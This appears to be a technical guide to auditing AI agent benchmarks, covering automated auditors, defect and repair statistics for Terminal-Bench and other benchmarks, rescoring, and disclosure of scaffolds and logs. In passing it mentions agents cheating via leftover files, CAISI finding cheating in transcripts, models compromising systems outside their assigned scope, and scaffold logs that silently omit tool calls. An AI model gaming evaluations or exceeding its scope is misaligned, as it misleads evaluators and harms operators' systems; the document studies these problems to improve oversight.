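
The 24 contradictions concern only five tasks. In one, the grader strips the minus sign from answers. In another, the question is about jackdaws but the grader's expected answer fits zebra finches. Tu and colleagues checked all five by hand but call them possible defects because the benchmark's maintainers haven't confirmed them.

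The other 111 of the 383 findings at least partly matched an expert revision. Adding the 24 contradictions gives 135 useful findings, or 35%. The published rate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 67.7%, but it covers only the 17 tasks that the experts had revised. Across all 50 tasks, 21 of its 66 findings matched a revision and 5 were strong contradictions, for a rate of 39%. Maintainers don't know in advance which tasks are defective, so the 39% rate is more useful for planning.

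### Auto Benchmark Audit sends an agent through the files

Benchmarks store their tasks in different ways, and a grader may depend on code in several other files. Auto Benchmark Audit, which Wang and colleagues released in May 2026, uses two agents to handle this.

A collector agent downloads the benchmark and works out what counts as a task. It then writes and runs a script that records each task's instruction and reference answer, along with the locations of the reference solution and grader. It also writes a note explaining how scoring works.

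An auditor agent follows these records and opens the files with ordinary command-line tools. In static mode it reads only the task's files, and in transcript mode it also reads the evaluated agent's actions and the test output. For each finding, the auditor cites the supporting files and suggests a repair.

The auditor judges severity as if five experienced developers in the field had been given only the instruction. An issue is major if no amount of expertise could supply the missing information, or if the tests check something other than what the instruction describes. An issue is minor if a competent developer could, with some effort, work out what the tests require. A task that is clear but very hard gets no finding.

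A human reviewer confirmed a major issue in the Terminal-Bench 2 task `install-windows-3.11`. The agent must set up a virtual machine that accepts keyboard input from another program, and it can do this in several ways. The test accepts only a connection at `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`, a path that isn't in the instruction.

*AgentSuite* (2026) describes another automated pipeline, COBA, which also looks for mismatches between the connected parts of a task.

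With Claude Opus 4.6, Auto Benchmark Audit matched 15 of the 24 BIXBench issues exactly, compared with BenchGuard's 13. Both matched 19 when partial matches count, and they tied on ScienceAgentBench. A two-issue difference is too small to show that the more elaborate method is better.

Auto Benchmark Audit also costs more, at about $0.60 per task with the newer Claude Opus 4.7, compared with $0.29 for running all five models through BenchGuard. On BIXBench, several cheap readings found more problems than one thorough investigation did.

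A single agent can sometimes do as well. Tu and colleagues also packaged their method as instructions for coding agents. OpenAI's Codex, following these instructions by itself, matched 20 BIXBench issues but only 7 of the 12 ScienceAgentBench defects.

### A quarter of tasks flagged

Wang and colleagues ran the static audit on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged at least one major issue in 8,819 tasks (25.7%) and only minor issues in another 15.1%.

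The 25.7% is a rate of flags, whether or not anyone confirmed them as defects. People reviewed 56 of the major findings and confirmed 73% strictly (95% interval roughly 60 to 83%) and 91% at least partly. The sample came from only 12 prominent benchmarks, so precision on the other 156 is unknown.

A human reviewer may reject a finding that looks convincing. One task in Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark, tells the agent to prefer official sources when it lists where models come from. The auditor flagged the task because the only source the grader accepts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a copy in a private user's repository. The reviewer disagreed, and Wang and colleagues don't say why.

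The audit can also flag too few tasks. On three benchmarks that people have examined closely, its major flags fall well short of the problems they found:

| Benchmark | Tasks with a major flag | Tasks with only minor flags | What people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 21 of 500 | 36 | 82 faulty tasks among the 138 that OpenAI reviewed |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 85 of 731 | 142 | 249 broken tasks, according to OpenAI's engineers |
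| Terminal-Bench 2 | 5 of 89 | 19 | 22 tasks in one set of proposed fixes |

Including minor flags brings the SWE-Bench Pro total to 227, close to OpenAI's count. But OpenAI has not published its task labels, so nobody can tell whether the two audits flagged the same tasks.

The static audit gave none of tau2-bench's 114 telecom tasks a major flag, even though one of the telecom tools wrongly adds data to suspended lines. The auditor mainly checks whether the instruction and the tests agree, so a clean result doesn't show that the tools work.

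The overall rate also depends on which benchmarks are included. Rates by category range from 13.2% for mathematics to 42.2% for safety, and many of the benchmarks are question sets with no agent. The rates for coding benchmarks (14.1%) and for agent and tool-use benchmarks (20.6%) are more relevant to an agent evaluation.

### Defects that Terminal-Bench's maintainers had already fixed

A proper test of recall needs a list of defects that didn't come from the auditing tool. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 supplied one when they proposed changes to 22 tasks without having seen the audit. Wang and colleagues extracted 21 issues from 18 of these tasks. In transcript mode, their audit matched 14 issues exactly (67%) and 17 at least partly (81%). It missed the unstated rule in `query-optimize` that the database file must not change, and the leftover files in `fix-git` that let an agent cheat.

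The 67% depends on what counts as an issue. Wang and colleagues left out four tasks whose fixes concerned computing resources or the reference solution, and the audit had matched none of them. Two of the four had run out of memory, which can make a capable agent fail. One of the 14 matches is also doubtful, because it concerns a test that downloads data from GitHub, a problem the maintainers' changes didn't address. Counting the two memory problems as misses and dropping the doubtful match gives 13 of 22, or 59%.

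Wang and colleagues compared 24 findings with the list, and 14 matched exactly. The other ten may still be real defects, because the maintainers didn't try to fix everything. Wang and colleagues also reviewed 11 findings on seven tasks that the maintainers hadn't touched, and strictly confirmed eight.

### What transcripts add

Wang and colleagues ran both modes on eight benchmarks. The share of tasks with a major flag was 8.5 percentage points higher when the audit included transcripts. Only the transcript audit detected environments that had changed since a benchmark's release.

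On average across benchmarks, the static audit also gave a major flag to only 53% of the cases that the transcript audit rated major, so an auditor who relied on files alone would miss or downgrade nearly half of them. Wang and colleagues still see this result as support for static audits.

Some of the additional flags could be false, since a model that sees an agent fail may tend to attribute the failure to the task. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that the transcript audit also flagged many tasks that the agent had passed. Human reviewers examined 25 of the audit's major findings on SWE-bench Verified and strictly confirmed 23 (92%). This rate isn't directly comparable with the 73% for static findings, because those came from 12 benchmarks.

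If transcripts are available, it is better to run both the static audit and transcript mode, because transcript mode can miss problems that are visible in the files, such as leaked tests.

The benefit also depends on how much of the run the prompt includes. When Tu and colleagues added the agents' complete programs to the ScienceAgentBench prompts, GPT-5.4's exact matches rose from 7 to 10 of 12. When they added only summaries of the runs on BIXBench, Gemini 3.0 Flash's matches rose from 11 to 16, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 13 to 8.

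### Testing each suspicion by running code

An auditing model can also test its explanation before it reports a defect. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on ELT-Bench, which asks agents to load data into a warehouse and turn it into specified tables. The grader compares these tables with the expected ones column by column. Tables from an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed this comparison in 81 tasks, with 660 mismatched columns in total.

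For each column, Claude Opus 4.5 read the task's files and the agent's database query. It then wrote and ran alternative queries to find one that reproduced the expected values exactly, and succeeded for 630 columns. For example, the agent had given one country's growth rate as 0.0441, but the expected value was 4.41. Multiplying by 100 made all 178 values match, so the agent's formula was right and only the unit differed.

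For the other 30 columns, no reasonable reading of the task produced the expected values. One column was supposed to mark posts by the "most influential user", but its expected values marked posts by two users with a reputation score of exactly 995, who ranked 306th and 307th.

A data engineer reviewed every diagnosis and attributed 218 of the 660 mismatches (33.0%) to the benchmark. Three other annotators classified a random sample of 50 and agreed closely on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault (kappa = 0.85).

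Of the 81 failed tasks, 67 (82.7%) had at least one of these benchmark errors. But the agent also made a mistake in 55 of those 67, so only 12 failed purely because of the benchmark.

The 33.0% may still be too low. Zanoli and colleagues repaired the grader, then had three engineers compare the agent's values with the expected ones in 15 columns that the repaired grader still rejected. By majority vote, the engineers judged the values equivalent in 7 of the 15. They may have been too lenient, since they saw only the values and the column's description, or more of the grader's errors may have been wrongly attributed to the agent in the audit. The audit covered only failed tasks, so it wasn't designed to find false passes.

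The model was much less reliable at correcting the 30 columns with wrong expected values. Three engineers independently wrote queries for these columns, and any two of them agreed on 58% of the columns on average. At least two engineers agreed with each other on 24 columns, and the model's correction matched theirs on 10 of those. A model can therefore correctly flag an expected value as wrong and still suggest a bad replacement. Zanoli and colleagues removed the 30 columns from the benchmark.

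### How a maintainer can triage the findings

Tu and colleagues sorted their 272 unmatched findings in under an hour, or about 13 seconds each. That is long enough to set aside weak complaints but not to confirm a defect. A maintainer can sort quickly in the first three steps below and spend most of the time on the fourth:

1. Check which commit the audit used, and close any findings that later changes have already fixed. Merge findings that a single repair would resolve.
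2. Open the cited lines. Reject the finding if they don't support the claim, or if the agent can find the supposedly missing information in its environment.
3. Describe a submission that would get the wrong verdict, either a correct one that fails or a wrong one that passes. If nobody can think of one, move the finding to a list of optional clarifications.
4. Build that submission and run the grader on it. If the dispute is about what the instruction means, ask two experts to solve the task without seeing the reference solution. If they reach different answers, the instruction probably needs more detail.
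5. Choose the repair separately from the diagnosis. The suggested fix may make the task easier or replace one wrong answer with another, so a person who knows what the task should measure has to approve it. Then run the grader again on the reference solution and the submission from step 4.
6. Record each finding as confirmed, rejected or unresolved, and give the reason. These records show the audit's precision on this benchmark and save the next auditor from repeating the work.
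7. Examine a random sample of tasks that the audit didn't flag. If 4 out of 50 turn out to be defective, a benchmark with 400 unflagged tasks probably has about 32 defective ones among them, although with such a small sample the number could be anywhere from about 13 to 75.

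## Estimate the distortion, repair the tasks and rerun

Once an auditor has confirmed some defects, they can correct the success rate by removing the defective tasks, rescoring the saved runs with a corrected grader, or repairing the tasks and running the agent again. These methods can give quite different results for the same agent.

A hypothetical agent passes 60 of 100 tasks. An audit finds defects in 20 of the 100 tasks. The agent passed 4 of those 20 and 56 of the other 80. In 12 of the 20 defective tasks, the only defect is in the grader.

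| Response | Result on the 20 flagged tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 passes | 60 of 100, or 60% |
| Remove them | No longer counted | 56 of 80, or 70% |
| Rescore the 12 with a faulty grader | 5 fails become passes and 1 pass becomes a fail, giving 8 passes | 64 of 100, or 64% |
| Repair and rerun all 20 | 8 fails become passes and 1 pass becomes a fail, giving 11 passes | 67 of 100, or 67% |

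If the repairs are sound, 67% is the best estimate for the benchmark as its authors intended it. The 64% figure is only partly corrected, because eight tasks are still defective. The 70% figure is accurate for the 80 sound tasks but too high for all 100.

### Why removal can overstate the correction

To score 70% on all 100 tasks, the agent would have had to pass 14 of the 20 repaired ones. It passed 11, because those tasks were harder than the rest even without their defects.

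To see how the error arises, let w be the share of flagged tasks, a the agent's pass rate on them before repair, b its pass rate on them after repair, and c its pass rate on the other tasks. Then:

gain from removal = w(c − a) = 0.20 × (0.70 − 0.20) = 10 points

gain from repair = w(b − a) = 0.20 × (0.55 − 0.20) = 7 points

The two differ by w(c − b), which is 3 points here. Removing the broken tasks therefore gives the right correction only if the agent passes the repaired tasks as often as the others. It overstates the correction if the repaired tasks are harder, and understates it if they are easier.

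Flagged tasks are often harder than the rest, because auditors tend to look first at tasks that agents fail, and complicated tasks have more parts that can go wrong. Of the 28 tasks that Terminal-Bench's maintainers repaired for version 2.1, 19 were rated "hard".

Removal still makes sense when nobody can repair a task. *ScienceBoard-Verified*, a corrected set of scientific computer-use tasks described in *ScienceCUA* (2026), has 37 revised tasks, and its developers removed only one task. Removal is also useful when nobody can rerun an old model, as long as every agent in the comparison is scored on the same remaining tasks. Another option is to report the range of possible scores on the full benchmark. The agent in the example would score 56% if it failed all 20 repaired tasks and 76% if it passed them all.

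### Score gains after removing flagged tasks

Wang and colleagues report that removing the tasks flagged in their audit raised average performance by 9.9 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2. Their summary writes these gains with a percent sign, but the caption of their chart of average gains gives them in points. Their leaderboard tables also use points. The top SWE-bench submission rose from 79.2% to 90.8%, which they list as a change of 11.6, not as the relative increase of 14.6%.

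The two averages apparently come from removing every task with a flag, including minor ones. Removing only the tasks with major flags had much less effect on the leading 15 submissions:

| Benchmark and tasks removed | Score gains | Largest change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all flagged | 10.7 to 13.2 points | 8 places |
| SWE-bench Verified, major only | 4.1 to 5.3 points | 4 places |
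| Terminal-Bench 2, all flagged | 5.7 to 14.8 points | 7 places |
| Terminal-Bench 2, major only | 3.1 to 9.3 points | 5 places |

The changes in rank reflect small differences in score. On SWE-bench Verified, one submission rose eight places and another fell eight, but their scores started only 2.0 points apart and finished 0.5 points apart.

These flags came from transcript mode. If the model flags tasks partly because an agent failed them, removing those tasks will raise scores even if nothing is wrong with them. Wang and colleagues cite as evidence against this bias that transcript mode also flagged tasks that agents passed, and on some benchmarks it flagged more of these than the static audit did.

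That result rules out only the extreme case, in which agent failure explains every additional flag. The model could flag some passed tasks and still wrongly flag others because the agent failed them. Wang and colleagues present the comparison as a chart without a test statistic, so it doesn't show how much bias remains. A stronger test would hide the outcome from the auditing model, or choose the flagged tasks using one group of agents and measure the gain on another.

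Even if the audit is unbiased, removing the flagged tasks can raise the score because those tasks were harder than average. An auditor can estimate this effect by instead removing an equal number of unflagged tasks that other agents solve about as often as the flagged ones. If the score rises by nearly as much, most of the original gain probably came from dropping hard tasks.

Keeping only tasks that people can solve has a similar drawback. LatchBio's *Human Verification of SpatialBench* describes a subset of 115 data-analysis tasks for which at least one expert, working only from the prompt and data, had reached an answer that passed the grader. Scores on the subset were 11.6 points higher on average, and the models' ranking did not change. The excluded tasks may have been defective, but some may have been too hard for the experts who tried them.

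### When saved runs can be rescored

Rescoring works if the defect did not affect what the agent did and the saved record contains everything the corrected grader needs. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), an update to a benchmark of office tasks, describes a task whose reference answer moved a meeting so that it ended at 18:30, although the prompt said that no meeting may end after 6 pm. An agent that correctly refused was marked as failing, and that run could be rescored from the transcript. Other tasks asked the agent to find the person with the fewest or most assignments, but the search tool returned at most five results. Those tasks need new runs because the limit affected what the agent could find.

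In the worked example, the 12 tasks with faulty graders meet the first condition, so the auditor can regrade them if the agent's final files still exist. Because the agent's work is the same, the changes in those verdicts are not due to random variation between runs.

If the final state is missing, an auditor can sometimes rebuild it. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) did this for 4,320 conversations from tau-bench's retail tasks. When tau-bench's grader replays the reference solution, it overwrites the agent's database and doesn't restore it. Tau-bench's own runner keeps the first verdict, which is correct. Chen's harness graded each conversation again after it had ended, when the database already held the reference solution's result. An agent that said goodbye without changing anything therefore passed the database check.

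Chen couldn't reproduce the original runs because the provider didn't offer fixed model versions. Instead, Chen replayed every recorded tool call on a clean database and compared the result with the expected one. The replay passed two checks. All 137 conversations that had ended at the step limit, and so had never triggered the fault, received the same verdict as before, and all 33,402 tool replies matched the recorded ones character for character.

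Rescoring lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. It turned 1,244 passes into fails and no fails into passes, as expected when a fault wrongly credits agents with the reference solution. The four agents lost between 24.0 and 33.6 points each, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first to third. Its original lead of 0.3 points could easily have been due to chance, but after the correction it trailed Qwen3.7-Plus by 8.8 points (95% interval 2.0 to 15.6).

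Developers can also rescore saved runs to check that a change to the grader has no unwanted side effects. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), a study of a data-analytics agent, reports six defects in its scoring code, three of them wrong denominators. Two corrections changed reported results. After each later correction, the developers rescored the saved runs and confirmed that task success and three other measures were identical.

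When a benchmark has several defects, the gain from each correction may depend on the others. Zanoli and colleagues re-evaluated a data-engineering agent on 203 target tables:

| Corrections | Tables passed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 22.7% |
| Grader only | 61 | 30.0% |
| Grader and wrong expected values | 66 | 32.5% |

Correcting the grader alone added 15 passes and correcting the expected values alone added 4, but making both corrections added 20, so at least one table needed both to pass. An auditor should therefore test the combined repair as well as each part, because the sum of the separate gains can differ from the combined gain.

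### Test the repaired tasks against chance

In the worked example, the result changed on 9 of the 20 flagged tasks after repair, and 8 of the 9 changes were from fail to pass. An exact sign test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if changes in either direction were equally likely.

The test ignores the 11 tasks whose result stayed the same. If the repairs had no effect, each of the nine changed results would be as likely to rise as to fall, like a coin toss. Nine tosses have 2⁹ = 512 possible outcomes. Eight rises can occur in 9 ways and nine rises in 1 way, so the chance of at least eight rises is 10/512. Including the equally extreme results in the other direction doubles this to 20/512, a two-sided p-value of about 0.04.

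That is fairly weak evidence. If seven changes had gone up and two down, the p-value would have been 0.18. The test also shows only that results changed, not whether the repairs are right. A repair that gives away part of the answer would also turn fails into passes.

The coin-toss assumption fails if the auditor chose the tasks because the agent had failed them. Suppose an agent has an even chance of passing each of several tasks, and the auditor picks only the ones it failed. The agent will pass about half of those on the next run even without repairs, and every result that changes will change from fail to pass.

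To avoid this problem, the auditor can rerun the original versions of the 20 tasks alongside the repaired ones, with the same model and settings. If the agent passes 5 of the originals this time, the estimated gain from repair is 6 tasks instead of 7. The sign test should then compare the repaired tasks with these new results, because they weren't used to choose the tasks. If 13% of verdicts changed between identical runs, as Liu and Han found, two or three of the 20 would change.

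Rerunning some of the 80 unflagged tasks also helps. If their pass rate changes noticeably, something else may have changed, such as the model version or the scaffold. They can't replace rerunning the original versions of the flagged tasks, because they were selected differently. If the budget allows several attempts at each version, comparing pass rates task by task gives a better estimate than a single attempt at each.

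Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* proposed a corrected Terminal-Bench 2.1 and suggested rerunning models only on the changed tasks. This would take far fewer runs than a full rerun, but it would leave out the controls. A benchmark maintainer replied that even limited reruns can be difficult because companies withdraw old models, and that frequent changes make scores harder to compare over time. For a withdrawn model, the only options are to rescore saved runs or remove tasks.

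### From Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 2.1

In May 2026, Terminal-Bench's maintainers released a version with repairs to 28 of its 89 tasks (31%). According to *Benchmarks as Software*, 11 of the 28 came from Z.ai's earlier audit, 5 from other public reports and 14 from a new audit, with two tasks counted twice. A task could have more than one kind of defect:

| Defect | Tasks | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
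| Instruction and grader disagree | 16 | In `polyglot-c-py`, the tests reject a folder that contains anything besides the source file | Change the tests |
| Something outside the task changed after release | 12 | `extract-moves-from-video` relies on a live YouTube link | Package the video with the task |
| Unsuitable environment or limits | 8 | `torch-pipeline-parallelism` runs out of memory | Raise memory from 4 to 8 GB |

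The official accounts differ on some details. The Terminal-Bench (2026) release note counts nine tasks, rather than 12, affected by outside changes, and Harbor's page for the dataset lists 26 modified tasks in total. The release note also attributes the problem in `query-optimize` to a mismatch between two database languages, while *Benchmarks as Software* describes an unstated rule against changing the database file. Comparing the task files would show exactly what changed.

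When an instruction and its tests disagreed, the maintainers required the repaired task to accept any solution that satisfied the instruction and reject the rest. They removed external dependencies where they could and pinned the versions of the others. They raised resource limits that were too tight, aiming for at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and grader needed. They did not adjust the difficulty to restore the old pass rate. They released each repair only after the reference solution passed and a maintainer approved the change.

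Some known problems may remain. Gabor found that the reference solution for `regex-log` wrongly accepts some IP addresses with leading zeros, and that the tests don't check for them. That task is not among the 28.

### What the repairs did to the scores

*Benchmarks as Software* compares 19 agents on the two versions. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12.1 points, and rose three places. The two weakest agents lost accuracy, perhaps because making a hard task solvable doesn't help an agent that rarely solves hard tasks.

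Across the 28 repaired tasks, the mean pass rate rose from 34.6% to 48.1%. If the other 61 tasks stayed the same, the average gain across all 89 was about 4.2 points, so the accuracy increase of over 10 points reported in the paper's summary can't be the average for the full set.

Most of the gain came from five tasks:

| Task | Pass rate on 2.0 | Pass rate on 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| `polyglot-c-py` | 5.0% | 80.0% |
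| `caffe-cifar-10` | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| `polyglot-rust-c` | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| `sam-cell-seg` | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| `torch-tensor-parallelism` | 15.0% | 66.7% |

Together they account for about four-fifths of the net increase. The maintainers changed only the tests in the two polyglot tasks, so anyone who had kept the agents' final folders could have rescored the old runs. For `caffe-cifar-10`, they changed the instruction, environment, tests, time limit, memory and number of processors, so that task needed new runs. The two pass rates don't show which of these changes mattered.

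Pass rates fell on ten tasks. The largest drop was in `overfull-hbox`, from 53.3% to 36.7%. A broken environment left the old grader with no correct answer to compare against, so it accepted work that the repaired grader rejects.

The paper doesn't report separate results for the 61 unchanged tasks, which would have been a useful control. Four of the repaired tasks are a rough substitute, because only their reference solutions changed and agents don't see those. Pass rates fell by 5.0 to 6.7 points on three of them and stayed the same on the fourth. Nearly all the published rates are multiples of 1/60, which suggests that agents attempted each version of a task about 60 times. With that few attempts, differences of this size could easily be chance, so the small changes on other repaired tasks are weak evidence that a repair had any effect. The jumps on the five tasks above are far too large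 to be chance.

Removing the 28 defective tasks instead of repairing them could also have overstated the correction. If the agents had averaged 55% on version 2.0, for example, their pass rate on the 61 unchanged tasks would have been about 64%, so removal would have raised the average by 9 points. Repair raised it by about 4. Wang and colleagues' gain of 9.6 points from removing tasks may be an overestimate for the same reason, although they flagged a different set of tasks and used different agents.

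The ranking of the 19 agents changed little. The Spearman rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958 (95% interval 0.881 to 0.979), where 1 means an identical order, and no agent moved more than three places. But a high correlation was likely, because the versions share more than two-thirds of their tasks and the agents range from very weak to very strong. The correlation supports the broad order of the agents but is much weaker evidence about which of two close competitors is better.

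### A scaffold gap that repairs did not remove

Even on the repaired tasks, replacing the Codex scaffold with Terminus-2 while keeping the same OpenAI model lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. At the standard time limits, the gap was about 20 points for GPT-5.4 and 30 for GPT-5.4 mini. Extending the limits to as much as 32 times the original nearly eliminated the gap for GPT-5.4 and shrank it to about 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini.

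Most of the difference was therefore in speed, as Terminus-2 could complete many of the same tasks but needed longer. More than half of all failed attempts on version 2.1 ran out of time. The share ranged from 18% with Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code, but the scaffolds were run with different sets of models, so these figures can't be used to rank them by speed.

Under the longer limits, the repairs also affected models differently. GLM 5.1 solved eight more tasks on version 2.1 than on 2.0 and overtook GPT-5.4, whose total barely changed. A developer choosing an agent for urgent work may want the standard limits, while someone measuring what a model can eventually do needs the longer ones. The maintainers allow 1.5 times what the reference solution needs, which guarantees only that the reference solution can finish.

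Changes to the environment can also help one scaffold more than others. Z.ai's repaired version of Terminal-Bench added a program whose absence had crashed Claude Code, and it included other environment fixes. Z.ai reports that the environment fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. An agent that never needed the missing program would have gained less, so the 5.5 points can't serve as a general correction for old Terminal-Bench scores.

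### Corrected ScienceAgentBench scores

The team behind ScienceAgentBench released a corrected version as part of *D3-Gym* (2026), after checking problems that BenchGuard had flagged. Tu and colleagues report these changes for several Qwen3 models:

| Model and measure | Original | Corrected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, success rate | 6.5% | 8.2% | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, success within three attempts | 11.8% | 13.8% | +2.0 |
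| Qwen3-14B, success rate | 9.1% | 10.3% | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, success rate | 14.7% | 15.0% | +0.3 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, valid execution within three attempts | 43.1% | 41.2% | −1.9 |

Every success rate in the table rose. The only score that fell was valid execution, which measures whether the agent's program runs and produces its output file, not whether the result is correct. Tu and colleagues interpret the decrease as the removal of undeserved credit.

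The evidence for that is weak. ScienceAgentBench has 102 tasks, so each task is worth about one percentage point, and the largest change in either direction is two tasks. If the scores came from new runs, chance alone could explain differences this small. Running each model several times on both versions would show whether the corrections had a consistent effect.

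## Publish what others need to find the remaining defects

Even a careful audit can miss defects, as Auto Benchmark Audit did in Terminal-Bench 2. Other people can find these defects, but they need the right material.

### What an outside auditor needs

| Item to publish | What an outsider can find with it |
|---|---|
| Pinned commits of the benchmark and scaffold | A tool or grader bug that one copy of the code still has and another doesn't |
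| The complete prompt as sent, for every task | Contradictory instructions, or text that the scaffold dropped |
| Tool definitions as sent | A missing tool, or a description that doesn't match the tool's code |
| Memory, time, turn and token limits, and network access | Killed containers, cut-off replies and answers copied from the web |
| Grader version, with its verdicts on the reference solutions and on empty submissions | A grader that rejects correct work or passes an agent that did nothing |
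| Excluded tasks, with reasons | A success rate that rose because hard tasks disappeared |
| Error counts by cause | Provider outages recorded as wrong answers, or runs that never reached the grader |
| Transcripts of passes and fails, with the agent's final files | False passes, false fails and shortcuts |
| A record of changes | A higher score that came from a repair, not from a better agent |

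A task-by-task record of changes would settle the disagreement between the official accounts of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Transcripts help evaluators as well as outsiders. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how the center used transcripts to find and fix cases of cheating in its own evaluations.

Several proposals cover part of this list. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, proposes that leaderboards require each submission to state its model, scaffold version, environment hash and dataset version. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a longer "Harness Card" that describes the scaffold's limits, tools, context management, retries, logging, output checks and permissions.

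To support their proposal, Zhang and colleagues tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, running each combination twice. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold moved it by 2.5 to 5. But they chose models with nearly equal scores, and their weakest scaffold had no retries or error recovery. They also count six cases where changing the scaffold reversed the ranking of two models, but three of these depend on a lead of one attempt in 200. Liu and Han, using different models and scaffolds, found that changing the model altered more verdicts than changing the scaffold did. The test by Zhang and colleagues therefore supports disclosing the scaffold, but not a general claim that scaffolds matter more than models.

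Safety results can depend on the scaffold too. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* cites preliminary OpenAI experiments that measured how often a model compromises systems outside its assigned scope. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when a production scaffold and system prompt replaced the research set-up.

A settings card describes what the scaffold should do. If the card specifies three retries and a bug prevents them, only the logs can show that they didn't happen. The Harness Card's minimum fields also omit the prompt's text and the versions of the benchmark and grader.

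Official guidance is at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft guide until March 2026, says consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) excludes agent evaluations, partly because scaffold design and sandbox configuration raise extra questions, but many of its practices still apply to them.

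### What twelve benchmark papers disclosed

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. The reports had used different scaffolds, and the official scaffold's version tag had since changed. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's repository, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite.

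They then audited the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older question or coding sets. One auditor read each paper and its public repository once, and scored each of five fields 1 (disclosed), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (absent). A paper's total is the unweighted average of its scores on the fields that apply to it.

| Field | What it asks for | Mean, 8 agent papers | Mean, 4 older papers |
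|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, tasks used and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness specification | Scaffold version, system prompt, tools, stopping rule and environment image | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling method, attempts per task and run date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | Named categories, with counts tied to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
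| Average of the papers' totals | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The totals for the agent papers ranged from 0.20 for SWE-bench and GAIA to 0.70 for AgentBench, a collection of eight environments. None of the eight papers identified its environment by a digest, a hash computed from the contents of the container image. Some gave a tag such as "latest", but a maintainer can later attach the same tag to a different image. Run dates matter too, because a provider can serve a new model under an old name.

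The scoring has some inconsistencies. AgentBench scored 1 for inference settings and SWE-bench scored 0.5, although both stated their sampling method, used one attempt per task, and did not name the software that ran the open models. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi also say the harness field lowers the agent papers' average, but removing it would reduce the average slightly, from 0.38 to 0.36.

They estimate that a second auditor might change two or three scores. Changing three of the agent scores by half a point would move the 0.38 by less than 0.04, so inconsistent scoring can't explain the gap between the two groups. The choice of papers is a bigger limitation, because these are twelve well-known papers rather than a random sample. The auditor also scored two of them (OSWorld and MLE-bench) from only the abstract and repository. Later papers that report results on these benchmarks may disclose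 much more about their scaffolds.

A high score also wouldn't guarantee that an outsider could find the defects. The five fields don't include memory limits, transcripts or a record of changes, and a hash of the system prompt is allowed in place of its text. Outsiders can use a hash to confirm that two evaluations used the same prompt, but they need the text to find contradictions.

The audit found omissions but no false statements, so Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend that the software write the disclosure file itself. They supply example patches of about 30 lines for two agent frameworks. This would save work, but a buggy scaffold may write an inaccurate file.

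### Why a scaffold's log can miss its own faults

A scaffold often uses the same code to process a model's reply and to save it. If that code discards a reply before saving it, the transcript has no visible gap. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this fault in the released version of SWE-agent, a widely used coding scaffold. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several, the scaffold rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection.

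In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved transcripts, with 19 transcripts affected. The replies containing those calls are missing too, so an auditor who searches the transcripts for commands that never ran would find nothing wrong.

A checksum shows only that a file hasn't changed since the scaffold wrote it, so it can't catch errors the scaffold made when writing it. Dai and colleagues made the scaffold aider omit a model's reply in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. Aider's checksums were valid in all 28.

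They used fourteen coding tasks to test what a reader can learn from such records. Eight recreate failures from production software with synthetic data, and six come from SWE-bench Verified. Five scaffolds ran each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for 140 runs. They repeated these runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran three of the scaffolds with GPT-5.5 for another 84.

Three models then read material from the first 140 runs, under three main conditions:

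- the final code alone
- the scaffold's record, plus the failing test's output before the run and the final code changes
- the same material plus an independent log

The readers had to name the software fault the agent was working on. In a separate test, they judged whether someone had altered the record. The researchers copied 115 records for this test and removed, changed or added one entry in each copy. Human volunteers judged the same copies.

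| Reader | Named the fault from code alone | With the record | With the independent log too | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17% | 91% | 89% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 14% | 74% | 72% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3% | 81% | 80% | 49% | 20% |
| Human majority | – | – | – | 37% | 10% |

The records were very useful for identifying the fault, but readers couldn't reliably tell whether a record was accurate. Dai and colleagues say the best model detected only half of the alterations, while Gemini detected 85% but also flagged 42% of the unaltered records. The models also overstated the share of their citations that rested on more than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

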